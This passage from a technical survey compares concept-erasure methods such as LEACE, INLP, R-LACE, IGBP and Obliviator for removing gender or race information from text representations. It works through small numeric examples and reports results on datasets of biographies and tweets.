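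An orthogonal projection sends each point to the nearest point on one particular line, but projecting onto a different line can move the points less on average. Guarding gender only requires that the matrix send the direction (1, 1) to zero. The orthogonal projection puts every point on the line x₂ = −x₁. LEACE puts them on x₂ = −x₁/4, which is closer to the first axis, where most of the variation lies. Belrose and colleagues prove that the same matrix is best for every squared distance that an inner product defines, so users need not decide how heavily to weight each coordinate.

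### Mean projection, SAL, R-LACE and SPLINCE

Mean projection, the simpler method that Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared with INLP, is the orthogonal projection in this example. It satisfies the condition exactly, although its designers had no proof that it would. Spectral attribute removal (SAL), by Shao, Ziser and Cohen, extends the idea to attributes with more than two values. It computes the covariance of every coordinate with every attribute value, finds the directions these covariances span, and projects them out orthogonally. SAL guards the attribute linearly if it removes all of those directions. An attribute with two values has only one such direction, and SAL is then the same as mean projection.

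R-LACE, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, trains a linear predictor of the protected attribute to lower its loss and a projection that may remove only k dimensions to raise it. This is hard to optimise because the average of two projection matrices is usually not a projection, so small steps lead outside the permitted set. R-LACE therefore also allows these averages during training, and alternates between updating the predictor and updating the matrix.

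When the predictor is a linear regression, the contest has an exact solution, which is to remove the direction of covariance with the attribute, (1, 1) in the example. INLP would instead remove the direction of the regression's weights, which are proportional to (0.25, 1). The group means would still differ, and a second round would delete the only remaining dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues also show that INLP finds the best directions for some other probes, such as partial least squares, which itself picks the direction of greatest covariance.

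None of these methods uses the target task's labels, so all of them can weaken the signal for that task. SPLINCE, which Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters introduced in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025), also requires the covariance between the vectors and the task label to stay exactly the same. Suppose that in the example only the first coordinate covaries with profession. SPLINCE must then send (1, 1) to zero and leave (1, 0) unchanged, and the only projection that does both is [[1, −1], [0, 0]]. It moves the points by a mean squared distance of 2, more than LEACE and less than the orthogonal projection. LEACE would cut the first coordinate's covariance with profession by a fifth. SPLINCE has no solution if the attribute and the label covary with the vectors in the same direction, because a projection cannot both delete and preserve that direction.

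The choice between these projections matters less if the next layer is linear and is retrained. In the example, LEACE turns each vector into (x₁ − x₂) times (0.8, −0.2), the orthogonal projection into (x₁ − x₂) times (0.5, −0.5), and SPLINCE into (x₁ − x₂) times (1, 0). All three keep only x₁ − x₂, so a retrained linear layer can make the same predictions from any of them. The same holds in higher dimensions for projections that delete the same directions. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, can make the predictions differ somewhat. The size of the edit matters mainly when the later layers are not retrained.

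### LEACE on gender in BERT

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on Bias in Bios, using the final-layer summary vectors of a frozen BERT model. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to this result with a similarly small change to the vectors, while INLP required a much larger one. LEACE was about a hundred times faster than R-LACE because it requires no training.

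The effect on profession predictions depended on whether the classifier was retrained. The gap in the table is the root mean square of the true positive rate (TPR) gaps.

| Vectors and classifier | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, before refitting the classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

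Before refitting, the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women also fell, from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting recovered less than a point of accuracy and brought back most of the TPR gap, probably because LEACE equalises the men's and women's means over the whole dataset, not within each profession, so a refitted classifier can use the differences that remain. Mean projection followed by refitting should give about the same result as the last row, because it deletes the same direction.

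To narrow the gaps, it may thus be better not to retrain the existing classifier after LEACE, if it remains accurate. This is rarely possible with INLP because it changes the vectors so much.

### What linear removal leaves behind

Two groups can have the same mean and still differ in other ways. If women's vectors lie at −2 and 2 on some coordinate and men's lie near 0, the means are equal, but the distance from zero still separates the groups. Equal means would hide gender completely if both groups had normal distributions with the same covariance, because the two distributions would then be identical, but text representations are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

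Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, measured how much gender information remains after linear removal. On the word vectors from the *Null It Out* experiment, a linear attacker recovered gender with 55.0% accuracy after INLP and 53.8% after R-LACE. A support vector machine with a radial kernel reached 94.4% and 92.5%. The same type of attacker had scored at chance after INLP in the original experiment, probably because of its settings or the details of the removal, not because the gender information was gone. On BERT's vectors for biographies, a network with two hidden layers recovered gender with 99.3% accuracy before removal, 95.8% after INLP and 98.6% after R-LACE.

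A linear final layer can also pass on protected information that linear removal leaves behind. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell showed this with a square in which men occupy two opposite corners and women the other two. Both groups have their mean at the centre, so LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged. Suppose the corners are at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and each class's weights in a four-class classifier are the coordinates of a different corner. At (1, 1) the four scores are 2, 0, 0 and −2, which the softmax converts into a probability of 78% for the correct corner.

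The leak arises because picking the highest of four scores combines several linear comparisons, and the combination is not linear. Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that the same leak occurs when a second classifier takes the first one's probabilities as input.

### Moving vectors onto a neural probe's boundary

The first attempts at nonlinear removal used kernels. A kernel implicitly computes many nonlinear features of a vector, such as products of its coordinates, and these methods apply linear removal to those features. This protects only against linear classifiers that use the same features. After removal with a kernel version of R-LACE, gender could still be recovered from the word vectors 96.2% of the time.

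Iskander and colleagues generalised INLP instead. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP), trains a neural network f to predict the attribute, with f(x) positive for one group and negative for the other. It then moves each vector to the place where f is zero and the probe cannot choose:

x′ = x − f(x) · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which the probe's score rises fastest. If f is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the formula reduces to INLP's projection, but if f is a network, the gradient can vary with x, so each vector can move in its own direction.

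Suppose women lie at −2 and 2 on one coordinate, and men at −0.5 and 0.5. A small network can learn to separate them with f(x) = |x| − 1. At x = 2 the score and slope are both 1, so the point moves to 1, where the score is 0. The woman at −2 moves to −1, and the men at 0.5 and −0.5 move outwards to 1 and −1. Distance from zero no longer reveals gender, and each point keeps its sign, which never revealed it. A linear projection could remove the gender information only by deleting the coordinate, which would also remove the sign.

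The formula above corresponds to the loss ½f(x)², whose gradient is largest for the vectors that reveal the most about the protected attribute. IGBP would move these vectors the least if it followed the gradient of the probe's ordinary loss, as adversarial training does, because that gradient shrinks towards zero as the probe's confidence increases.

The removal must be repeated, because a new probe can find a different boundary after one round. The experiments on biographies used up to 50 rounds. Each round's network must also run every time the classifier is used, whereas INLP's rounds can be combined into a single matrix. The table gives the results for frozen encoders, with BERT for the biographies and DeepMoji for the tweets. Gaps are in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

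| Method | Profession accuracy | TPR gap | Gender recovered | Sentiment accuracy | TPR gap | Race recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 79.9 | 15.6 | 99.3 | 73.9 | 30.2 | 75.7 |
| INLP | 75.7 | 13.5 | 95.8 | 69.6 | 17.6 | 62.3 |
| R-LACE | 79.8 | 13.5 | 98.6 | 73.0 | 13.5 | 61.9 |
| Kernel version of R-LACE | 78.2 | 13.7 | 97.4 | 72.9 | 29.3 | 73.6 |
| IGBP | 78.8 | 9.9 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 9.2 | 56.5 |

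IGBP narrowed the gaps most and lowered accuracy by about one point on each task. The attacker could still predict gender with accuracy well above the 54% it would get by always guessing the same gender. The probe's size barely affected the results, and most of the benefit came from replacing the linear probe with any nonlinear one.

### Penalising every smooth dependence

IGBP removes what its probes happen to find. Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to measure dependence directly, without a trained probe, through the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). Covariance misses the difference between women at ±2 and men near 0, but the covariance of gender with |x| would catch it. HSIC adds up the squared covariances over a whole family of smooth functions of the representation and the attribute. With n texts, the estimate is

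HSIC = (1/n²) · trace(K H L H).

K holds the similarity between every pair of representations, L holds the similarity between each pair's attribute values, and H subtracts averages. The result is large when texts about the same gender have more similar representations than texts about different genders.

An encoder could reduce HSIC to zero by giving every text the same vector, so Obliviator also rewards dependence on what should stay: the original vector, the vector from the previous round and, if available, the task labels. In each round, a small network first learns to map the vectors to new ones that depend less on the attribute but still depend on what should stay. Obliviator then finds functions of the new vectors that correlate strongly with what should stay and have zero covariance with the attribute. The outputs of these functions become the input to the next round.

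Training in rounds matters because a single deeper network, trained in one go, left gender information in the vectors. When Akbari and colleagues tried this, a support vector machine still recovered gender about 80% of the time, although their neural attackers scored at chance. The neural attackers matched the support vector machine after the team compressed the vectors with the second step, so the information had been present in a form that was hard for a network to learn from. For their main tests they therefore used the best of ten attackers, three networks and seven support vector machines.

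Obliviator brought recovery by these attackers close to chance on the two tweet tasks and the biographies. With fine-tuned BERT models, the best earlier method tested still left recovery 12 to 14 points above chance.

### How the cost rises with skew

Obliviator removes information gradually, so Akbari and colleagues could measure how much accuracy was lost with each further step. They did this on the dialect tweets, using DeepMoji's vectors and no task labels. They varied the skew, meaning the share of happy tweets in African-American English and of sad tweets in Standard American English. Each cell gives sentiment accuracy, with the TPR gap in percentage points in brackets.

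| Skew | No removal | Race recovered 75% | Race recovered 65% | Race recovered 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 75.4% (13.6) | 75.3% (10.3) | 74.8% (9.2) | 74.5% (9.1) |
| 60% | 75.6% (24.1) | 74.7% (13.2) | 72.9% (9.5) | 69.6% (10.5) |
| 70% | 74.2% (32.1) | 73.9% (29.9) | 68.8% (12.5) | 62.8% (9.2) |
| 80% | 72.4% (38.2) | 70.4% (23.5) | 64.1% (9.2) | 57.8% (9.2) |

Hiding race lowered accuracy by less than one point on balanced data, but by more than 14 points at 80% skew, where the classifier did little better than chance. Akbari and colleagues attribute the difference to the skewed sample, which gives a biased estimate of how race and the representation depend on each other. A more basic reason is that, at 80% skew, knowing the sentiment is enough to identify the dialect 80% of the time, so a method that hides dialect in such data must also hide much of the sentiment.

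The last stage of removal had the worst tradeoff. At 80% skew, lowering race recovery from 65% to 55% reduced accuracy by six points, left the TPR gap unchanged and raised the parity gap from 2.0 to 6.7 points. Stopping earlier would have been better for the gaps, but hiding the attribute required accepting these losses.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the encoder. On the biographies, Obliviator lost less profession accuracy with vectors from Llama 3.2 (1B) and DeepSeek's 7B model than with BERT's. With DeepSeek's vectors and profession labels, it hid gender almost completely with little loss of accuracy. Akbari and colleagues conclude that much of the trade-off comes from how a particular encoder mixes the two properties, not from a link between them in the world. That seems right for the part of the loss that varies between encoders, but differences in base rates still set a minimum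 loss that no encoder can avoid.

### Rebuilding the vector from everything except gender

Obliviator preserves information by rewarding dependence on the original vector, measured by HSIC. Simai and colleagues argue that this is the wrong reward. Two representations can have the same HSIC with the original vector but retain different amounts of information about it, and rescaling a representation changes its HSIC without losing any information. They measure preservation by reconstruction instead.

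Their model, published in October 2026, is an autoencoder with one change. An encoder turns the vector x into a code z of 512 numbers, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z. The decoder also receives the person's gender, c. Training minimises

(reconstruction error of x from z and c) + λ · HSIC(z, c).

Since the decoder already has the gender, z gains nothing by carrying it, and the second term penalises it for doing so. Anything else that z omits makes the reconstruction worse. In terms of information, if z is independent of c, then

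I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C).

The left side is the information the code keeps about the original vector. The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the vector once gender is known, which the encoder cannot change. The second is the uncertainty about the vector once both the code and gender are known, which is zero if reconstruction is perfect. A code that is independent of gender and allows perfect reconstruction therefore keeps as much information about the vector as any such independent code can.

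The proof that such a code preserves all other content assumes that this content is independent of gender, which is not true of professions in the biographies. Simai and colleagues tested what happens without independence by generating data from three hidden numbers and making the first increasingly dependent on the attribute. Attackers never predicted the attribute better than chance. As the dependence grew, the code gradually lost the first number, which would have revealed the attribute, and kept the other two.

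The improvement over Obliviator on the biographies is large. The table shows profession accuracy when gender recovery is about the same. Always guessing "man" would be right about gender 53.7% of the time.

| Encoder | Gender recovered | Obliviator, without and with profession labels | Autoencoder, no profession labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 56% and 61% | about 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 56% to 65% | about 70% |
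| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | about 50% to 70% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | about 63% | about 66% to 74% | about 81% |

BERT's profession accuracy was 80.5% before removal, and hiding gender lowered it by roughly 6 points instead of 20 to 25. A separate test of the settings gave 72.3% profession accuracy at 54.7% gender recovery, a slightly different point on the same trade-off curve. Three other types of attacker recovered gender between 54.3% and 56.8% of the time. Training took about 9 minutes, compared with 25 for a long Obliviator run without profession labels.

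The advantage was smaller on the tweets. The autoencoder matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels when the task was predicting mentions, and beat it on sentiment when little race information remained. One attacker, a nearest-neighbour classifier, still recovered race 57.3% of the time on the mentions data, where guessing gives 50.1%.

Simai and colleagues also tested independence without an attacker. They computed HSIC on new tweets, shuffled the race labels 500 times, and checked whether the real labels gave a higher value than shuffled ones usually did. With samples of 1,000 tweets, the test never detected dependence in the erased codes. With 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples for mentions and 10 of 20 for sentiment. The erased codes therefore still contain some information about race, but detecting it takes thousands of examples.

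### Removal inside large language models

All the methods so far edit one vector just before a classifier. A language model has dozens of layers, and deleting gender from one may achieve little if a later layer can recompute it from the words of a résumé. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE to every layer in turn, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit and apply LEACE at the first layer, then run the edited vectors through the second layer before fitting LEACE there, and so on. Fitting all the layers on the unedited model would fail because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

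Here the later layers stay fixed, so the size of the edit matters a lot. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the LLaMA and Pythia models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the loss in predicting text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. With SAL, the model did worse than one that used only the frequency of each word, which would score 2.90. Grammar is central to predicting text, so removing gender or race should raise the loss much less, but the experiment did not include them.

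In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks asked commercial and open models whether to interview job candidates whose names signalled different races and genders. Earlier studies had found that instructing models to avoid bias removed differences between groups. This stopped working when Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. Models also inferred race from cues such as a candidate's college, with no sign of this in their written reasoning.

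For the open models, Karvonen and Marks used a simple synthetic dataset to find directions in the internal vectors that correlate with race and gender. While the model ran, they replaced each vector's component along those directions with a fixed neutral value. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1, and the models' general performance changed little. The directions also worked on realistic applications that were quite unlike the synthetic texts. This matters in practice because an employer cannot collect labelled examples for every job.

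Simai and colleagues tested whether edits that change a model's behaviour also hide the attribute from attackers. They took Llama-2-7B's last internal vector after the model had read a biography, and converted it to the opposite gender by giving their autoencoder's decoder the other label. They compared this with three simpler methods that shift or rescale the vectors. All four methods usually made the model favour words of the new gender. New attackers recovered the original gender 78.1% of the time from the untouched vectors, 89% to 99% of the time after the simpler edits, and 63.3% of the time after the autoencoder's conversion. The simpler edits probably made recovery easier because they move women's vectors one way and men's the other, which leaves a trace of where each began. The autoencoder's conversion also reduced the accuracy of predicting profession from 56.2% to 49.5%.

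## What removal does to the target task

Removing a protected attribute can leave a classifier's accuracy on the target task unchanged, lower it by a few points or reduce it to chance. INLP has produced all three results. The outcome depends largely on how strongly the attribute correlates with the task label and whether the test data contain the same correlation as the training data.

### INLP on tweets

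Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP inside a classifier on the dialect tweets. They used 50,000 tweets for each sentiment and each dialect, and varied how strongly sentiment correlated with dialect.

| Skew | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | TPR gap before | TPR gap after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
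| 80% | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

On balanced data, INLP lowered accuracy by one point but did little to reduce the gap between groups. At 80% skew, it cut the gap by two-thirds and lowered accuracy by 17 points. The accuracy loss jumps from 4 points at 60% skew to 15 at 70%. Stopping after about 180 rounds would have avoided some of the loss at 80% skew.

### Why the cost depends on the test data

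Before removal, accuracy rises with skew. This suggests that the test tweets were as skewed as the training tweets, so a classifier could improve its accuracy by using dialect to predict sentiment. Doing so would lower accuracy on balanced test data.

Let s be the share of test examples with a common combination of label and attribute, c the accuracy on those examples, and r the accuracy on the rare combinations. Then

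accuracy = s · c + (1 − s) · r.

Removal usually lowers c, because the shortcut is gone, and may raise r. Overall accuracy improves only if the gain in r is more than s/(1 − s) times the loss in c. That factor is 1 on balanced data and 4 at 80% skew.

The earlier hypothetical classifier was right about 95% of the common combinations and 55% of the rare ones. If removal changes both figures to 80%, accuracy falls from 87% to 80% on test data with 80% skew, but rises from 75% to 80% on balanced test data.

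Two adversarial training experiments fit this pattern. Both trained on tweets with 80% skew. Elazar and Goldberg's adversary lowered sentiment accuracy by 2.7 points on a skewed test set, while a single adversary in Han and colleagues' experiments raised it by 2.7 points on a balanced test set. The encoders also differed, so the test data may not be the only reason for the opposite results.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of the accuracy INLP would have had on balanced tweets. If the TPR gap is the same for happy and sad tweets, it equals c − r, and the published figures are then enough to calculate both accuracies.

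| Skew | Common combinations | Rare combinations | Balanced test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% → 83% | 61% → 61% | 75% → 72% |
| 70% | 92% → 73% | 54% → 49% | 73% → 61% |
| 80% | 93% → 70% | 48% → 55% | 71% → 63% |

By this estimate, about half of the 17-point loss at 80% skew came from losing the shortcut. The other 8 points would have been lost on balanced data too, so INLP must also have deleted information about sentiment. At 70% skew, even the rare combinations seem to have lost accuracy.

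The right test set depends on what the reader wants to know. Test data with the skew expected in use show how accurate the classifier will be in practice, while balanced data show how much of the target task's signal remains after removal.

### INLP on biographies

Ravfogel and colleagues trained on 255,710 biographies and tested on 98,344, without fine-tuning the word vectors or BERT. The last two columns give the correlation between a profession's TPR gap and its share of women.

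| Representation | Accuracy before | After INLP | TPR gap before | After INLP | Correlation before | After INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 | 0.894 | 0.670 |
| Averaged word vectors | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 | 0.896 | 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 | 0.883 | 0.470 |

With word vectors and BERT, INLP halved the gap and lowered accuracy by five to six points. It also weakened the gap's correlation with the share of women far more than deleting names and pronouns had, even though it left those words in the text.

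The rise in accuracy with word counts is odd, because deleting information cannot help the best possible classifier when training and test biographies come from the same pool. The rise must come from a change in how well the classifier fitted the data. Deleting 100 directions from a representation with one coordinate per word removes very little, but it may have reduced some overfitting. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy with word counts fell slightly, from 77.6% to 77.1%.

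### Why studies disagree about the cost on biographies

In published results, applying INLP to BERT's vectors lowers target-task performance by between 0 and 11 points. *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes from Neural Representations* (2023), which studies removal when nobody knows which attribute value belongs to which text, reports the largest drop.

| Study | Accuracy before | Accuracy after INLP | TPR gap after INLP |
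|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.095 |
| Iskander and colleagues | 79.9% | 75.7% | 0.135 |
| Haghighatkhah and colleagues | 74.7% | 74.7% | 0.065 |
| *Erasure of Unaligned Attributes* | about 79% | 68% | 0.08 |

Test skew is an unlikely explanation, because in the standard split gender and profession are linked in the same way in the test and training biographies. This shared link helps explain why none of the studies found a gain with BERT.

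The first three studies end within a point of one another but differ in their accuracy before removal. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used the same 300 rounds as the original experiment, but their classifier started six points lower. The apparent lack of any loss is therefore due more to the starting classifier than to INLP. A logistic regression that stops training early, or has poorly chosen regularisation, can easily score several points below what the vectors allow. Refitting the last layer after the projection can recover those points, which can hide a real loss.

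The number of deleted directions also matters. Averaged word vectors of this kind usually have 300 dimensions, so 150 rounds of INLP delete about half of them. In the rerun, this lowered accuracy from 77.9% to 73.6%. One mean projection per profession, 28 in all, left accuracy at 75.6% and produced a slightly smaller TPR gap (0.092 against 0.103). With BERT, the 28 projections gave 75.2% accuracy and a gap of 0.083, while the extra rounds of INLP gave a narrower gap but lowered accuracy by another half a point. For word counts, Haghighatkhah and colleagues report a gap of 0.001 after mean projection. That figure is hard to believe, because the test data contain only a few hundred rappers and chance alone should produce a gap of several points in a profession that small.

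*LEACE* deletes a single direction and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points after refitting, but left a gap of 0.158. INLP's larger loss of accuracy was therefore partly the result of reducing the gap further. This tradeoff worsens as more is deleted. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), whose method lets the user set how many dimensions to keep, found that beyond a certain point on the biographies, deleting more hid little additional gender information and considerably reduced profession accuracy.

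The 11-point loss remains unexplained. The researchers had to match genders to biographies by clustering, but for BERT's vectors the clusters matched perfectly, so wrong labels are not the cause. The cause could be more rounds of projection, or probes trained on all professions together. An overall figure also doesn't show which groups lose accuracy, so *Do Not Harm Protected Groups in Debiasing Language Representation Models* (2023) measures each group separately.

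### How a gender probe comes to delete profession

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, trace the damage to the probe. A gender probe uses whatever separates women's vectors from men's, which can include profession when profession is correlated with gender. They prove that this can happen even when gender and profession occupy separate coordinates and the gender coordinates alone identify everyone's gender, so that using profession adds nothing to the probe's accuracy.

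A two-dimensional example shows why. The horizontal coordinate represents gender, with women on the right and men on the left, and the vertical coordinate represents profession, with nurses above zero and surgeons below. A profession classifier that ignores gender uses only the vertical coordinate, and the ideal gender probe uses only the horizontal one. Suppose the rare combinations of gender and profession lie further from the centre than the common ones, as in the first four rows of this table.

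| Person | Position (gender, profession) | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Male surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Female surgeon | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Male nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |
| Another female nurse | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |

A vertical boundary through the centre separates the women from the men, with the nearest people one unit away. A boundary tilted by 45 degrees also separates them perfectly, and the nearest people are 1.41 units away. A support vector machine selects the boundary with the widest margin, which is the tilted one. Logistic regression converges to the same boundary if it trains long enough on data that a line can separate.

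The probe's direction is now half gender and half profession, and INLP removes it. The first female nurse and the male surgeon are projected to the same point, so no classifier can tell them apart. The second female nurse drops below zero, and the profession classifier labels her a surgeon. The male nurse had the same profession coordinate but stays above zero, so the classifier's predictions now depend on gender, which it previously ignored.

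A probe trained to predict gender may also rely on profession, so INLP's projection can alter both features. Kumar and colleagues call this mixing, and prove that later rounds cannot undo it. In the extreme case, the probe relies on profession alone, and the first round deletes profession while leaving gender untouched. With enough rounds, INLP can delete every feature that correlates with the attribute, including those the target task needs.

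### How an encoder can satisfy the adversary and still use gender

Their second theorem concerns adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg had shown that a new attacker can recover the protected attribute even when the adversary used in training fails to. In the example below, a new attacker would also fail, but the encoder still uses gender.

Suppose there are equal numbers of female nurses at (1, 1), male surgeons at (−1, −1), female surgeons at (1, −3) and male nurses at (−1, 3). The encoder must turn each position into one number. The classifier predicts "nurse" if that number is positive, and the adversary must also guess gender from its sign.

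If the encoder keeps only the profession coordinate, the classifier is always right, the adversary is right half the time, and the narrowest margin is 1. If the encoder instead adds the two coordinates and divides by √2, it outputs 1.41 for every nurse and −1.41 for every surgeon. Both accuracies are unchanged, but the narrowest margin is now 1.41, so an objective that rewards wide margins favours the second encoder.

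The harm appears with new people whose profession is less obvious. A woman at (1, 0.5) scores 1.06 and gets the label "nurse", while a man at (−1, 0.5) scores −0.35 and gets the label "surgeon", although their profession coordinates are identical. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about the examples nearest the boundaries, the full adversarial objective also favours an encoder that uses the attribute.

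### Removing an attribute that the classifier never used

The proofs assume conditions that real encoders may not meet, so Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments on four datasets.

| Dataset | Target task | Attribute to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words, such as "never" |
| PAN16 tweets | Does the tweet mention another user? | Gender |
| Dialect tweets | Sentiment | Race |
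| Synthetic text | Does the text contain a number word? | Length of the text |

The INLP tests began with clean classifiers, which could not learn the attribute as a shortcut because their training examples all had the same attribute value, such as tweets by women only. For the real datasets, these classifiers were fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a variant of BERT. Removal should not change a clean classifier, so any change counts against the method.

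They then froze each classifier, including its last layer, and ran about 20 rounds of INLP with probes trained on data of varying skew. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell to chance at every skew above 50%. On the two tweet datasets, it fell below 60%. On the synthetic text, it fell to 50% at every skew, and faster at higher skews.

Stopping INLP when accuracy first dropped would still have left a classifier that relied on the attribute more than before. The researchers tested this on synthetic text by changing a text's length, the attribute being removed, and checking whether the prediction moved. At 80% skew, accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the original classifier had not used length.

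These results also undermine a common way of interpreting language models, because accuracy dropped after INLP even in classifiers that were not using the deleted property. *Amnesic Probing* takes such a drop as a sign that the model was using the property.

Adversarial training did little better. On MultiNLI it reduced the classifier's reliance on negation words, but that reliance stayed well above zero, and on the tweets it made no significant difference. When Kumar and colleagues started from a clean classifier, adversarial training increased its reliance on the attribute. None of the adversary weights they tried, from 0.00001 to 2, removed the reliance completely.

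### The spuriousness score

Outside synthetic text, researchers can rarely change the attribute and nothing else. Kumar and colleagues therefore estimate a classifier's reliance on it from the rare combinations, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Their spuriousness score for a classifier f is

ψ(f) = | 1 − Acc_f(rare) / Acc_clean(rare) |,

where Acc_clean(rare) is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. If the clean classifier is right about 80% of the rare combinations and f about 56%, the score is 0.3. On the synthetic text, the score agreed well with the direct test, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.95 in two settings. Judging by the reported p-values, each correlation rests on about six data points.

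The score is useful because it measures predictions, whereas an attacker's accuracy measures only what a representation contains, but it can be misleading. A classifier that guesses at random gets 0.375 in this example, although it uses no attribute. One that is right about 88% of the rare combinations gets 0.1, worse than the clean classifier's 0, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. The clean classifier is also an imperfect standard. For the dialect tweets, it trains only on Standard American English, but half of the rare combinations may be in the other dialect. If it does badly on those, every other classifier looks less dependent on dialect than it is. Reporting the accuracy on the rare combinations alongside the score avoids most of these problems.

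### Does retraining the last layer repair the damage?

The main experiments changed the vectors fed into the last layer but did not retrain the layer itself. INLP was designed to include that retraining, so these experiments test it under harder conditions than it was designed for.

In the retrained runs, which Kumar and colleagues report in an appendix, accuracy fell less than with a fixed layer, but still by more than 20% on the three datasets shown when the skew exceeded 80%. Early stopping had the same side effect in a weaker form. On the synthetic text at 80% skew, accuracy first dropped two rounds later, and a change of length then shifted the predicted probability by about 10 points. On the real datasets, the layer was retrained after each round on just one pass through at most 8,000 training examples, which may have been too little for it to adapt. Still, retraining cannot restore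 a distinction that the projection has erased, such as the one between the female nurse and the male surgeon, who are both at (0, 0).

The experiments are also severe because each encoder had been fine-tuned for one yes-or-no task and contained little information about the attribute, so a probe trained on skewed data mostly picked up information about the task. The biographies are a milder case, with 28 professions and an encoder that had not been fine-tuned, and there 300 rounds of INLP lowered accuracy by about six points. INLP can therefore reduce accuracy to the level of guessing in bad conditions, but it won't necessarily do so on every dataset.

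### Probes trained within one class

These experiments trained each probe on all labels together. For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues instead train each probe on examples with a single task label, which removes the problem in the two-dimensional picture. All the nurses have the same profession coordinate, so that coordinate can't help a probe trained only on nurses to predict gender. The probe's boundary is therefore vertical, and the projection removes gender and keeps profession.

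Real nurses' biographies vary in how strongly they indicate nursing, and if the men's are less typical, a probe trained on nurses will still pick up some of the profession signal. INLP's own results on tweets suggest that this matters. Those experiments used within-class probes and still lost 15 to 17 points at the two highest skews, and the estimate above attributes 8 to 12 of those points to a real loss of sentiment information.

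*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why the choice of probe data matters so much. The work is on images, but the proofs apply to any vectors. When a binary label and a binary attribute are correlated, a representation can hide the attribute from linear probes both across the whole dataset and within each label only if it also loses the linear signal for the task.

The earlier surgeon example, with base rates of 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women, shows why. Suppose a linear score averages d higher for surgeons than for others, among both men and women. The men's overall average then exceeds the women's by 0.4d, only because a larger share of the men are surgeons. Linear guarding makes the two averages equal, so it has to raise the women's scores by 0.4d relative to those of men with the same label. On average, male surgeons then score only 0.6d above women who are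 not surgeons, while female surgeons score 1.4d above men who are not.

He and colleagues use this to predict AUROC, the chance that a random surgeon outscores a random non-surgeon, for scores that follow normal distributions with equal spread. If d is two standard deviations, that chance is 92% for every pairing before guarding. After guarding, it falls to 80% for male surgeons compared with female non-surgeons and rises to 98% for female surgeons compared with male non-surgeons. The first pairing makes up 49% of all pairs and the second only 9%, so the overall figure falls to about 87%.

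### Do smaller edits avoid the problem?

LEACE and mean projection delete a direction computed from the group averages, so they don't depend on the few points nearest a boundary. In the two-dimensional picture, with equal numbers of the first four people, the women's average is (2, 0) and the men's is (−2, 0). Mean projection then deletes exactly the gender coordinate, whereas INLP would have deleted a mixture of the two coordinates.

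When the data are skewed, the deleted direction again includes some profession information. If 80% of the people belong to the common combinations, the averages become (1.4, 0.6) and (−1.4, −0.6). After the deletion, the female nurse at (1, 1) has a profession coordinate of 0.48 and the male nurse has one of 1.93. Both stay on the correct side of zero, so the damage is milder than INLP's, but the female nurse is now much closer to being mislabelled.

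When the attribute and the target label are strongly correlated, even a minimal edit can substantially reduce performance on the target task. He et al. applied LEACE to vector representations of chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC from 0.907 to 0.731. A nonlinear classifier lost only about 0.02, because the information remained in a form that a linear classifier could not use.

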